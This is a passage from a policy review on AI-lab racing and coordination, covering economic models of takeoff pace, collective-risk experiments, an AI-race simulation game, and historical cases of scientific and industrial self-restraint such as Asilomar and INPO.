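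Gan compares the race with a rule that sets the same research share for all three labs, at the level that is best for them as a group. The 37-month figure in the table below comes from applying Gan's formula, and the other figures are Gan's own.

| Arrangement | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
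| Common rule that may delay arrival by at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Race in which each lab counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Race in which speed doesn't help to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The chance falls further, to 4.1%, only if the labs follow a common rule and also put 25% of their computing power into safety.

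A research share of 0.06% is close to a halt, but the labs still finish the race because their computing power grows almost 3,000-fold in 69 months. The rule that allows only a year's delay looks much more like the pacing lab heads have proposed, and it leaves the chance of catastrophe near one in two.

Labs race in this model because they compete for the prize and because each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, though a catastrophe would destroy all three labs' businesses. Gan measures both effects by calculating how much one more month of delay must reduce the total risk, which adds up month by month, before a lab accepts the delay. Under the common rule, the reduction must be 0.25 percentage points, just enough to make up for getting paid later. A racing lab requires a reduction of Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of labs, r the monthly discount rate, κ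 the advantage from a month's lead, and π the prize's share of the industry's value. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, that comes to about 8.3 points, or 33 times as much, and the contest accounts for 7.5 of those points.

The contest and labs' disregard for part of the danger they add multiply each other's effects, so the share of the problem due to the contest depends on which is removed first. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger it adds can be tempted by a prize a third as large. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. If labs first start to count all the danger they add, removing the contest afterwards closes only 39% of the gap. The average of the two is 65%, and it falls to 44% in a version where racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%. The contest therefore matters a great deal, but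 the evidence that it is the main cause is weak.

### More labs, one careful lab, and open research

Gan finds that with two labs instead of three, research falls to 11% of computing power and the chance of catastrophe falls to 53%. With four or five labs, each puts everything except its safety share into research, and the chance rises to 81%. These figures assume that the industry's total danger at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each extra lab instead adds its own danger, each may race less hard, but total risk still rises as the number of labs grows from one to five in the cases Gan calculated.

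In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also find that when an industry's resources are split among more firms, less goes to safety and more to speed. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In their model, once the number of firms passes a critical level, firms race to build AGI even though each expects to be worse off if it succeeds. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win (Harris School of Public Policy, 2026). Such a firm would have good reason to ask for regulation while it keeps racing.

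The economists disagree about how rivals respond when one lab slows down alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down too if the lab can make its commitment credible. In Gan's model with three labs, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too if the prize is worth more than three times what a lab keeps whether it wins or loses, and by speeding up if it is worth less. Gan's main scenario is exactly at this threshold, so a small slowdown by one lab doesn't change its rivals' pace.

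One lab can reduce the risk more by cutting its research drastically. If it limits research to 0.06% of its computing power, its two rivals reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is worthwhile, but it is only about a quarter of the reduction when all three labs follow the same limit, and the careful lab makes most of the sacrifice.

Gan also concludes that a voluntary pledge by all the labs would fail, because each would gain by breaking it. This follows from the assumption that every lab picks one research share and keeps it for the whole takeoff, so no lab can punish another for cheating. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to a broken promise, so promises can hold without a court to enforce them. Together, the papers suggest that a pledge will do little unless the labs can detect violations and respond to them.

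Full openness would remove both causes of the race in Gan's model. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance all of them. Each lab would then weigh the danger against the benefits in the same proportion as the whole industry, and would choose the same slow pace as under a common rule. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, which gives them a reason to race again. The model also omits foreign rivals, who would read the findings too. Publishing these findings would reveal much more than letting an evaluator check on a lab, and it would help anyone outside the agreement who wanted to build a dangerous system.

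Requiring labs to devote more computing power to safety only partly reduces the risk of catastrophe if they remain free to choose their speed. When Gan raises safety's share of every lab's computing power from 5% to 25%, the labs take that power from their customers and also raise research's share from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%. Gan therefore expects the White House accord, which sets no limit on speed, to make AI somewhat safer at best and not to slow the race.

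### How far to trust the numbers

Gan took the 18-month takeoff and the 75% chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Both figures are judgements rather than estimates from data. Gan assumed the 50% research share, then set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose that share. The racing row of the table therefore mostly reflects the model's inputs. The model's result is the comparison with the other rows, which depends on the same inputs.

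The fit also fails in plausible cases. If the takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of the contest makes the labs settle on a 50% share. A short takeoff packs the same danger into fewer months, so hurrying through the dangerous stages reduces exposure to it more. This does not mean the labs would hold back, because they race even harder in takeoffs of 9 or 12 months if Gan keeps the contest at its original strength.

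The fit also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, because labs would then put more than half their computing power into research even without a contest. Gan notes that the median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%. Those estimates also cover futures without such a takeoff, so the model should use a higher number, but nobody knows how much higher.

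The paper also has only one author, Gan, who used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the code. Gan checked the output, but the paper came out in November, so other economists have had little time to test it.

The labs in Gan's model, like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's, care only about their own profits. The common rule also maximises the labs' payoffs, so a rule that counted the public's losses would presumably be stricter. Gan leaves revenue from current customers out of the labs' goals, so the model can't show whether that revenue would make a slowdown easier or harder.

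The most important assumption is that safety improves with time. Fudenberg and Koh's safety line rises at the same speed whatever the firms do, and Gan's labs keep learning about safety while they hold back on capabilities. If Gan's labs learned nothing about safety in that time, delay would only prolong the period of living with dangerous models, and in Gan's main scenario even labs under a common rule would not slow down. If a slowdown instead moved researchers from capabilities to safety, the safety line would rise faster and pacing would look better than it does in either paper.

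### Where the models agree

The models use different assumptions, so the points on which they agree deserve more trust than any single percentage. In every model except perhaps the one in which catastrophe cancels out, labs can end up racing even though they would all do better if they all held back. A bigger advantage from coming first makes this worse, whether it comes from enmity, a race decided by small leads, or a large commercial prize. In the models that vary the number of competitors, having more competitors usually increases the danger.

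Gan's calculations also show that restraint by all the labs achieves more than restraint by one. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, a firm that slows down alone ends up worse off if its rival never responds. The models differ most on whether one lab's example will lead others to follow. The answer depends on necessary assumptions, such as how much labs trust each other and what they think the prize is worth.

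## What laboratory experiments and simulations show

Models of races between AI labs assume that everyone works out their best move exactly. In laboratory experiments, people face similar choices and earn money depending on what they and the others do. Researchers can change one condition at a time, such as the chance of disaster, and see whether people cooperate more. Many of the experiments that are relevant to AI come from research on climate change, where countries are also tempted to let others make the sacrifice.

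### Paying to avoid a shared loss

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment in which each member of a six-person group received €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account held at least €120 by the end, everyone kept the money they had left. Otherwise, they risked losing all of it, with a probability that differed between groups.

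A fair share was €20 per player. The table compares a player's expected payoff if everyone paid that share with the expected payoff if nobody paid.

| Chance of losing everything if the group falls short | Everyone pays €20 | Nobody pays | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At a 10% risk, the groups were right not to pay. At 90%, each player stood to end up with five times as much if the group succeeded as if it failed, but half the groups still narrowly failed. The greater danger made people cooperate more, as the two-lab example predicts, but it wasn't enough by itself, even though everyone knew the exact odds.

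Those players could see one another's payments but could not make promises. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a version by Tavoni and colleagues in which three players had to pay the maximum in the first three rounds while the other three paid nothing. This left the second three richer when the free choices began, and they mostly kept paying less. When players could make non-binding announcements of how much they intended to give, many more groups succeeded, because the rich players offered to make up the difference and the poor ones believed them. That is encouraging for AI labs of unequal size, though in this game everybody could see the payments and knew how much was enough.

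### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how groups behave when they don't know how much they must contribute to avoid a loss. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into 40 groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and up to ten expensive ones at €1 each. Every chip earned each member of the group €0.05, whoever bought it. If the group bought too few, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

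In some groups, the students knew only a range for the number of chips needed, the size of the loss, or both. A spinning wheel picked the actual values after they had bought their chips.

| Chips needed | Loss for each member if the group falls short | Average chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
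| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Cooperation broke down when students didn't know the threshold, but uncertainty about the loss did no harm. The students who didn't know the threshold proposed higher targets, about 166 chips on average compared with about 150, and then bought half as many. When the threshold was certain, 98% of students bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When only the threshold was uncertain, 82% bought fewer than they had pledged. Each of the two failures in the top row happened because one student broke a pledge.

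The prices explain the difference. If the group needs 150 chips and each member plans to buy 15, a member who buys none saves €6 but makes the group fall short, and so loses €15 plus €0.75 in earnings from the chips. Buying is still better when the loss from falling short could be anywhere from €10 to €20, since even €10 is more than the €6 saved.

Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 and the group plans to buy 200 chips, which is the only way to be safe. Each missing chip adds one percentage point to the chance of the loss. A chip costs €1 but is worth only €0.20 to the member who buys it: €0.15 in reduced risk and €0.05 in earnings. Because the same chip is worth €2 to the ten members together, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. One person's contribution can determine whether disaster happens when the threshold is known, but when it is uncertain, the contribution only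 shifts the odds a little, and most of the benefit goes to other people.

By the same reasoning, a group can cope with only a limited amount of uncertainty. If the possible thresholds span w chips, one more chip reduces a member's expected loss by €15/w. An expensive chip costs €0.95 after the €0.05 in earnings, so a member who expects the others to buy their share should buy too only if w is below about 15.8 (15/0.95). Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) compared ranges on both sides of that limit in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, again with ten groups of ten for each range.

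| Chips needed | Width of the range | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The figures in the top and bottom rows match the 2012 results exactly, so they probably come from the same groups rather than an independent repeat. The drop between widths of 10 and 20 is the important result, because the theory predicted roughly where it would happen.

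In reality, people may start out with a vague idea of the danger and learn more along the way. Hurlstone and colleagues tested this with 40 groups of six players. Each player had $40 and ten rounds to pay in. If a group fell short of its target, its players lost 90% of the money they had left. Some groups knew from the start that the target was $120. The others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, and some of these received a surprise warning halfway through that narrowed the range.

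| What players knew about the threshold | Groups that paid in at least $120 |
|---|---|
| Exactly $120 from the start | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 30% |
| Narrowed to $84–156 halfway through | 40% |
| Narrowed to $108–132 halfway through | 70% |

The precise warning clearly raised payments in the second half. Its effect on the success rate could be due to chance, since each row had only ten groups. Even after that warning, only 20% of groups paid in the $132 ($22 per player) that would have made them completely safe.

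### What a blurred line means for AI

Nobody knows which level of capability would make an AI model catastrophically dangerous. A lab deciding whether to hold back for another month therefore faces much the same choice as a student deciding whether to contribute another €1 chip. The lab alone bears the losses from the delay, which only slightly reduces a risk that everyone shares. The students' behaviour under uncertainty also seems similar to that of AI labs: they set ambitious goals together, pledged less than the goals required, and then contributed even less.

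Forecasts would have to improve a lot to help. When Barrett and Dannenberg cut the range of possible thresholds from 100 chips to 20, no group became safe. A vague warning is still better than none, since Hurlstone and colleagues cite earlier work in which people contributed more with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold.

In the chip game, a generous student can buy a chip that someone else didn't. Coordination on AI is harder in this respect, because a single lab can cross the danger threshold and a more careful lab can't undo that.

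Coordination on AI may be easier than in these experiments because the potential loss is larger. In Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, a loss ten times as large lets cooperation survive a range of possible thresholds ten times as wide. If each student had stood to lose €150, that range could have been about 158 chips wide, so full cooperation could have lasted even with a threshold anywhere from 100 to 200. Their experiments didn't test this. If the formula is right, uncertainty about the danger line would prevent a slowdown among companies that count only their own lost profits, but need not prevent one among people who think the catastrophe would be vastly worse than a delay.

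AI labs could also agree on a limit that everyone can measure, even if nobody is sure it is the right one. But the known threshold worked in the experiments because falling short of it guaranteed a loss. A limit that labs choose would need some other penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg point to trade restrictions that make a country lose more than it gains by staying out of a treaty. OpenAI has proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed people, but the proposal includes no penalty.

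### Hearing the news together

Kyle Thomas, Steven Pinker and two colleagues tested whether it matters *how* people learn that cooperation would pay. *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* reports four experiments, which involved 1,033 people according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. In the task that the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* describes, a baker can profit from working with a butcher who makes hot dogs, but the butcher makes them only when the price is high enough. The researchers varied how the day's price reached the two:

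- A messenger told the baker but not the butcher.
- The messenger told both, but the butcher didn't know that the baker knew.
- The messenger told both, and the butcher knew that the baker would hear the price, but didn't know that the baker knew this.
- A loudspeaker announced the price to everyone.

More people took the risk of working together after the loudspeaker announcement than after any of the messages. The price was the same in each case, so the difference came from what people could assume about their partner. The experiment is a controlled test of the idea that a joint public statement can encourage cooperation in a way that private assurances between lab heads cannot.

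*Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (2026), which Pinker co-wrote, proposes that people track only a few layers of what people know about each other's knowledge, and treat an obviously public event as a sign that all the other layers exist too.

The butcher and the baker face an easier problem than AI labs do, because neither gains by tricking the other into cooperating and both can trust the loudspeaker. The experiment is therefore better evidence about labs in a stag hunt than about labs in a prisoner's dilemma.

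### People playing an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play the heads of two rival technology companies. Their main analysis covers 338 players. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that had a 20% chance of ending each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, but risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. This risk rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

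The next table shows what each player could expect if both always made the same choice over nine rounds, the average length of a game under these rules.

| Maximum risk | Points each if both always play Safe | Points each if both always play Unsafe | How often people chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

People chose Unsafe just as often at 90% risk as at 60%, even though two players who never took precautions would lose almost everything at 90%. The researchers had predicted in advance that the higher risk would make people more careful, and that people's general attitude to risk would influence their choices, but the data supported neither prediction. People did choose Unsafe more often at 10%, but the researchers added that condition later. About 69% of its players came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% condition,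 so some of the difference could come from who was playing.

When Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns, they found in one of their main analyses that the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had done so in the previous round. This looks like the spiral of distrust that Askell and colleagues warn about. But the pattern was found after the fact, and it narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance in another analysis that allowed for lasting differences between pairs.

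The evidence for the title's claim, that falling behind makes people act unsafely, is weaker. If both sides had just played Safe, players who were behind tended to choose Unsafe more often, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. However, among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those in the lead were estimated to be more likely to choose it again. The setback also hurts only the winner, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt the loser too, so the experiment tests how people cut corners under competition but is only a loose test of how they treat a shared danger.

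*Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game, is much closer to real AI politics, but it isn't a controlled experiment. Teams act as governments, such as the United States and China, and companies, such as Microsoft and Baidu, that are trying to build AI powerful enough to transform the world. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) collects what three lead facilitators learned from almost 200 hours of play, over 43 games between 2020 and 2024.

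Good endings almost always required coordination between teams that had strong reasons to compete. The company teams generally raced each other, and often stressed safety when talking to governments but gave it low priority internally. Cooperation usually came only when a government stepped in, for example by nationalising companies or partnering with them. Even when teams agreed to slow down, they struggled to trust one another, and deception was common. Theft of AI models or the secrets behind them was among the most common events. Several teams often reached the most powerful AI at the same time, and a side that feared losing sometimes used military force to stop the other from deploying it.

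These observations come from an independent interviewer who questioned the facilitators systematically. Nobody deliberately varied features such as inspections between games, so the games can't show what caused cooperation to fail. The designers built the game around a race and wanted it to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, so it is unsurprising that players raced and that racing ended badly. The reports of deception are more informative because they concern what players did after agreeing to hold back.

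### From a few euros to billions

The success rate of eight groups in ten is not an estimate of the chance that AI labs will agree on a slowdown. The students were anonymous, played for small sums and were accountable to nobody. Lab heads know one another, have kept or broken promises before, and can lose their jobs if investors or boards turn against them. They also have far more to gain from winning and, if they are right about the danger, could lose their lives. It isn't clear whether these differences would make them more or less cooperative than the students.

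The effect of changing a condition is more likely to carry over outside the laboratory, particularly when a theory predicted it and a controlled experiment confirmed it. Theory predicted, and experiments confirmed, that cooperation collapses when the threshold is uncertain. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that future experiments add monitoring, commitments, liability or a coordinated slowdown to the race, which would test some of the remedies being discussed for real AI labs.

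## When scientists and industries restrained themselves before

Scientists and companies have sometimes held back work because they thought it was dangerous, and risked careers or profits to do it. The cases below are famous ones. Appeals that everyone ignored mostly left no record, so these cases make success look more common than it is.

### Physicists and the secret of fission

In January 1939, news reached New York that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If each split releases enough neutrons to split more nuclei, it causes a chain reaction, which could power a city or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee who had worried about chain reactions since 1933, wanted to keep the crucial neutron measurements from Nazi Germany.

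Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs what happened from letters and interviews. When Szilard suggested secrecy, Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the possibility of a bomb, which he thought unlikely, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that the bomb would work.

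On 2 February, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris. Szilard later recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that he had told Joliot nobody should publish if fission turned out to release neutrons. In the letter as Weart summarises it, Szilard was more tentative. He wrote that steps might be necessary, that nobody had decided anything, and that a cable might follow. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission, but didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

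The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. Fermi reluctantly gave way to Szilard and another physicist, Edward Teller, and asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold the Columbia papers. When Fermi heard about the French article, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission. He also argued that if the Americans stayed silent, Joliot would have to join them, because they would see his results while he couldn't see theirs. A group can put pressure on its rivals this way by withholding useful results, but an AI lab can't do so by delaying a training run, because its rivals lose nothing.

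On 31 March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Physicists would have lost much less by keeping quiet under this arrangement. Two leading British physicists agreed to support it, and a competing group in Washington promised to cooperate.

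Joliot refused within about a week. He believed in open science, and he and his colleagues thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. They found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. If others published first, they might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also expected the private manuscripts to reach Germany anyway, and an inaccurate American news report had convinced them that the main result was already out. Like a lab that races in the two-lab example, Joliot saw little danger and had little trust in his rivals. Weart thinks Joliot might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi or another famous physicist had written to him.

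Columbia then released its papers after a delay of only a few weeks. On 22 April, *Nature* published a French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

The outbreak of war led physicists in France, Germany and Britain to withhold fission results by the end of 1939, but Americans still published freely. Szilard held back his own paper on nuclear reactors and persuaded a few others to do the same. He also suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications that would have built their reputations, but the government's uranium committee left decisions about secrecy to the scientists. Columbia asked Fermi not to publish his finding that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. German scientists later got this measurement wrong and relied on a very scarce alternative,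 so withholding Fermi's result may have slowed their work.

In June 1940, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee showed the sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers and planned to publish them later, with their original dates. Within weeks it controlled all American publication on fission, without government involvement. The physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but the country was now "essentially on a war basis". Szilard had asked for much the same sacrifice in 1939, but Breit held a position at the National Research Council, needed only American journals and laboratories to agree, and wrote while France was falling.

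This success is weaker evidence that an AI slowdown could work than it first appears. The physicists kept information from an enemy but continued their research, and the United States built the bomb. AI labs already keep many findings secret, which makes it harder for them to check on each other. Still, Breit's committee shows that competing scientists can agree on a rule within weeks once they all see an emergency.

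### Biologists and recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, usually *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. In 1971, Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*. A colleague telephoned him in alarm because the virus might cause cancer in people. Berg dropped the experiment some months later, as Cobb (2025) recounts in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*.

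In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and nine other scientists asked researchers everywhere to put off two types of experiment. The first could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The moratorium was to last until researchers understood the hazards better or could stop the molecules from spreading. The signatories admitted that the danger was unproven and that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile experiments.

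The people who drafted the recommendations asked only for caution with a third, much wider group of experiments, which joined ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA. They couldn't agree on how dangerous these experiments were, according to *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010).

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says that compliance with the moratorium was universal, although many scientists protested. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so it is safer to say that there were no known violations. The moratorium was easier to keep because its signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who were among the scientists with the most to lose from a delay. It also helped that, according to Peterson, Britain's Medical Research Council essentially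 banned the experiments, and a company selling the necessary enzymes enclosed a notice telling customers not to use them for the deferred work.

In February 1975, about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should follow the moratorium. Some feared that calling any experiment hazardous would make the moratorium permanent, while others feared that governments would ban the research if scientists seemed careless. Berg later recalled that the debate turned when someone suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment and matching the precautions to it. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of precaution. The lowest required lab coats and banned eating at the bench, while the highest required air locks, showers and filtered air. Researchers would also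 use bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory. Most work could then go ahead, but the most dangerous experiments, such as copying genes for toxins, would have to wait.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), a federal agency that funds medical research, turned these recommendations into guidelines in June 1976. An early draft was so much weaker that 48 biologists signed a protest, and the committee tightened it. According to Peterson, experiments resumed in mid-1976, almost two years after the letter.

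The NIH had no legal power to regulate research and too few staff to check on laboratories, but it could set conditions for the scientists it funded. Later, the US health secretary had the Food and Drug Administration announce that it would approve products of the new technique only if their makers had followed the guidelines. Congress considered several bills but passed none, partly because scientists lobbied to leave the matter with the NIH. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, however, passed a binding ordinance in 1977.

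*Pathogen Security* praises the scientists for avoiding restrictive legislation by acting first. That was a good outcome if the legislation was unnecessary, which it probably was. Workshops in 1977 and 1978 concluded that the worst fears would not come true, Peterson reports no escapes from laboratories, and the NIH gradually relaxed its rules. If the danger had been greater, the same lobbying could have done a lot of harm.

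### What the biologists left out

Critics say the organisers of Asilomar kept the question too narrow. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground*, the emphasis was on the conditions under which the research should proceed rather than whether it should. Berg later wrote that the scientists had feared a public debate would lead to crippling restrictions, according to *Trust in Science*. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes how the American debate then moved from the ethics of altering human beings towards regulation and accidental leaks.

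The conference's most serious omission, biological warfare, was deliberate. In his opening remarks, the biologist David Baltimore called recombinant DNA possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare, then ruled the subject out of discussion. One working group wanted the conference to call for a treaty against military use, but the organisers left this out of the statement they put to the vote. Cobb notes that the Soviet Union had already started a programme to develop such weapons. A group can agree more easily on accidents in its own laboratories than on what a hostile government might do. AI labs could make the same mistake by agreeing on safety tests but avoiding the question of whether to build much more powerful systems.

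Money was already weakening the biologists' restraint. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, points out that Stanford filed a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the moratorium. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, then broke the new safety rules in the race to copy the insulin gene. Frontier AI labs are more like these competitors than like the university scientists of 1974.

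The biologists could also make their work safer by weakening the bacteria and testing whether the weakened strains survived outside the laboratory. Nobody has a similarly reliable way to contain a highly capable AI model or to test whether it would be safe after release.

### An early warning about mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. Many of life's molecules come in only one of two mirror-image forms, like a left or right hand. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms, so immune systems might fail to recognise it and natural predators might be unable to digest it. Some of the scientists had hoped to build mirror cells. The group asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to support the work, unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe.

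Biologists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss which research to rule out, since mirror-image molecules on their own may be useful as medicines. The appeal hasn't been tested against strong incentives to ignore it. The 38 scientists thought that a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away, so most biologists gave up only a distant goal, and no company was earning money from it. AI was at the equivalent stage before language models were profitable. The case is still encouraging, because experts warned of a danger in their own field before anyone could create it.

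### Promises with and without penalties

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The main American chemical trade association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a programme whose members promised to improve their safety and environmental records.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) tested whether members kept that promise. They used a federal register of toxic emissions to compare members' plants with non-members' over several years, adjusting for plant size and industry. Members didn't improve faster than non-members, and seem to have improved more slowly. Firms that polluted more than others in their industry were more likely to join.

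Dirty firms had the most to gain from a respectable label, and in those years the programme had no outside inspectors and didn't expel members that failed to improve. The study can't show how the same firms would have behaved without Responsible Care. But it compares members with non-members instead of relying on a famous success, and it gives good reason to doubt that a shared scare and a public promise are enough to make an industry restrain itself.

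American nuclear operators faced a similar threat to their reputation and created a stronger institution in response. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* describes INPO's self-regulation as a surprising success. The operators were hostages in the sense that another bad accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them, including the most careful.

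The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects each plant with teams that include experienced staff from other operators. It keeps its ratings from the public but shares them with the heads of the companies, who can see which peers are falling behind. In the 1980s, INPO repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In 1987, federal regulators shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then pressed the company's board for changes, and the top executives left. Peer pressure seems to have worked best when it was backed by a regulator that could shut plants down.

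The operators also have a financial interest in one another's safety. Their mutual insurer considers INPO's assessments. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, the operators of all the other reactors must help pay if damage from an accident exceeds the responsible plant's insurance.

The comparison with AI is weakest on competition. American electricity companies in the 1980s mostly had local monopolies, so they didn't lose customers by sharing safety lessons or spending time on repairs. An AI lab that pauses to fix a problem can lose customers to rivals within weeks.

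### Would shared liability make AI labs watch each other?

Suppose five AI labs had to share the cost of any accident equally, and one of them caused $50 billion of damage. Each of the others would lose $10 billion, so they would have a reason to pay for inspections. But the careless lab would pay $10 billion instead of $50 billion, which gives it less reason to be careful, a problem economists call *moral hazard*. Sharing the cost makes AI safer only if the labs inspect one another and charge the riskier ones more.

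Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, looks at when insurers succeed in regulating the companies they cover. They can inspect a company, charge it according to its risk, refuse to cover it, or pay for safety research. They have also failed, in ways such as charging too little in order to win customers or rewarding superficial compliance. Trout thinks insurance could help most with rare catastrophes, which companies tend to underestimate and which may cost more than they could pay. For frontier AI, he recommends a single specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the labs, that would cover a few large developers against catastrophes. He expects this would happen only if the law required it.

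Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company didn't fund the research. No insurer can compensate anyone for human extinction, so premiums would reflect only disasters that leave survivors to make claims. Insurance might still reduce the risk of extinction if the precautions that prevent smaller disasters also prevent extinction.

Customers can also punish firms that refuse inspection. Maurer's *Self-Governance in Science* describes how Underwriters Laboratories, an independent safety-testing service, was formally optional, yet companies regularly lost market share if they didn't use it. AI labs would face similar pressure if large customers bought only models that an outside evaluator had approved.

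### When restraint became profitable

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974, two chemists warned that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, opposed regulation for years and mostly stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when new American rules seemed unlikely.

In 1985, scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning dramatically. DuPont supported international limits on CFCs in 1986. Governments agreed to cut production in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and the next year DuPont promised to stop making CFCs altogether. By then it hoped to sell substitutes, which cost more than CFCs and had little chance in the market unless the law restricted every producer. The scientific evidence also mattered, and it is difficult to say how much each contributed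 to DuPont's change of position.

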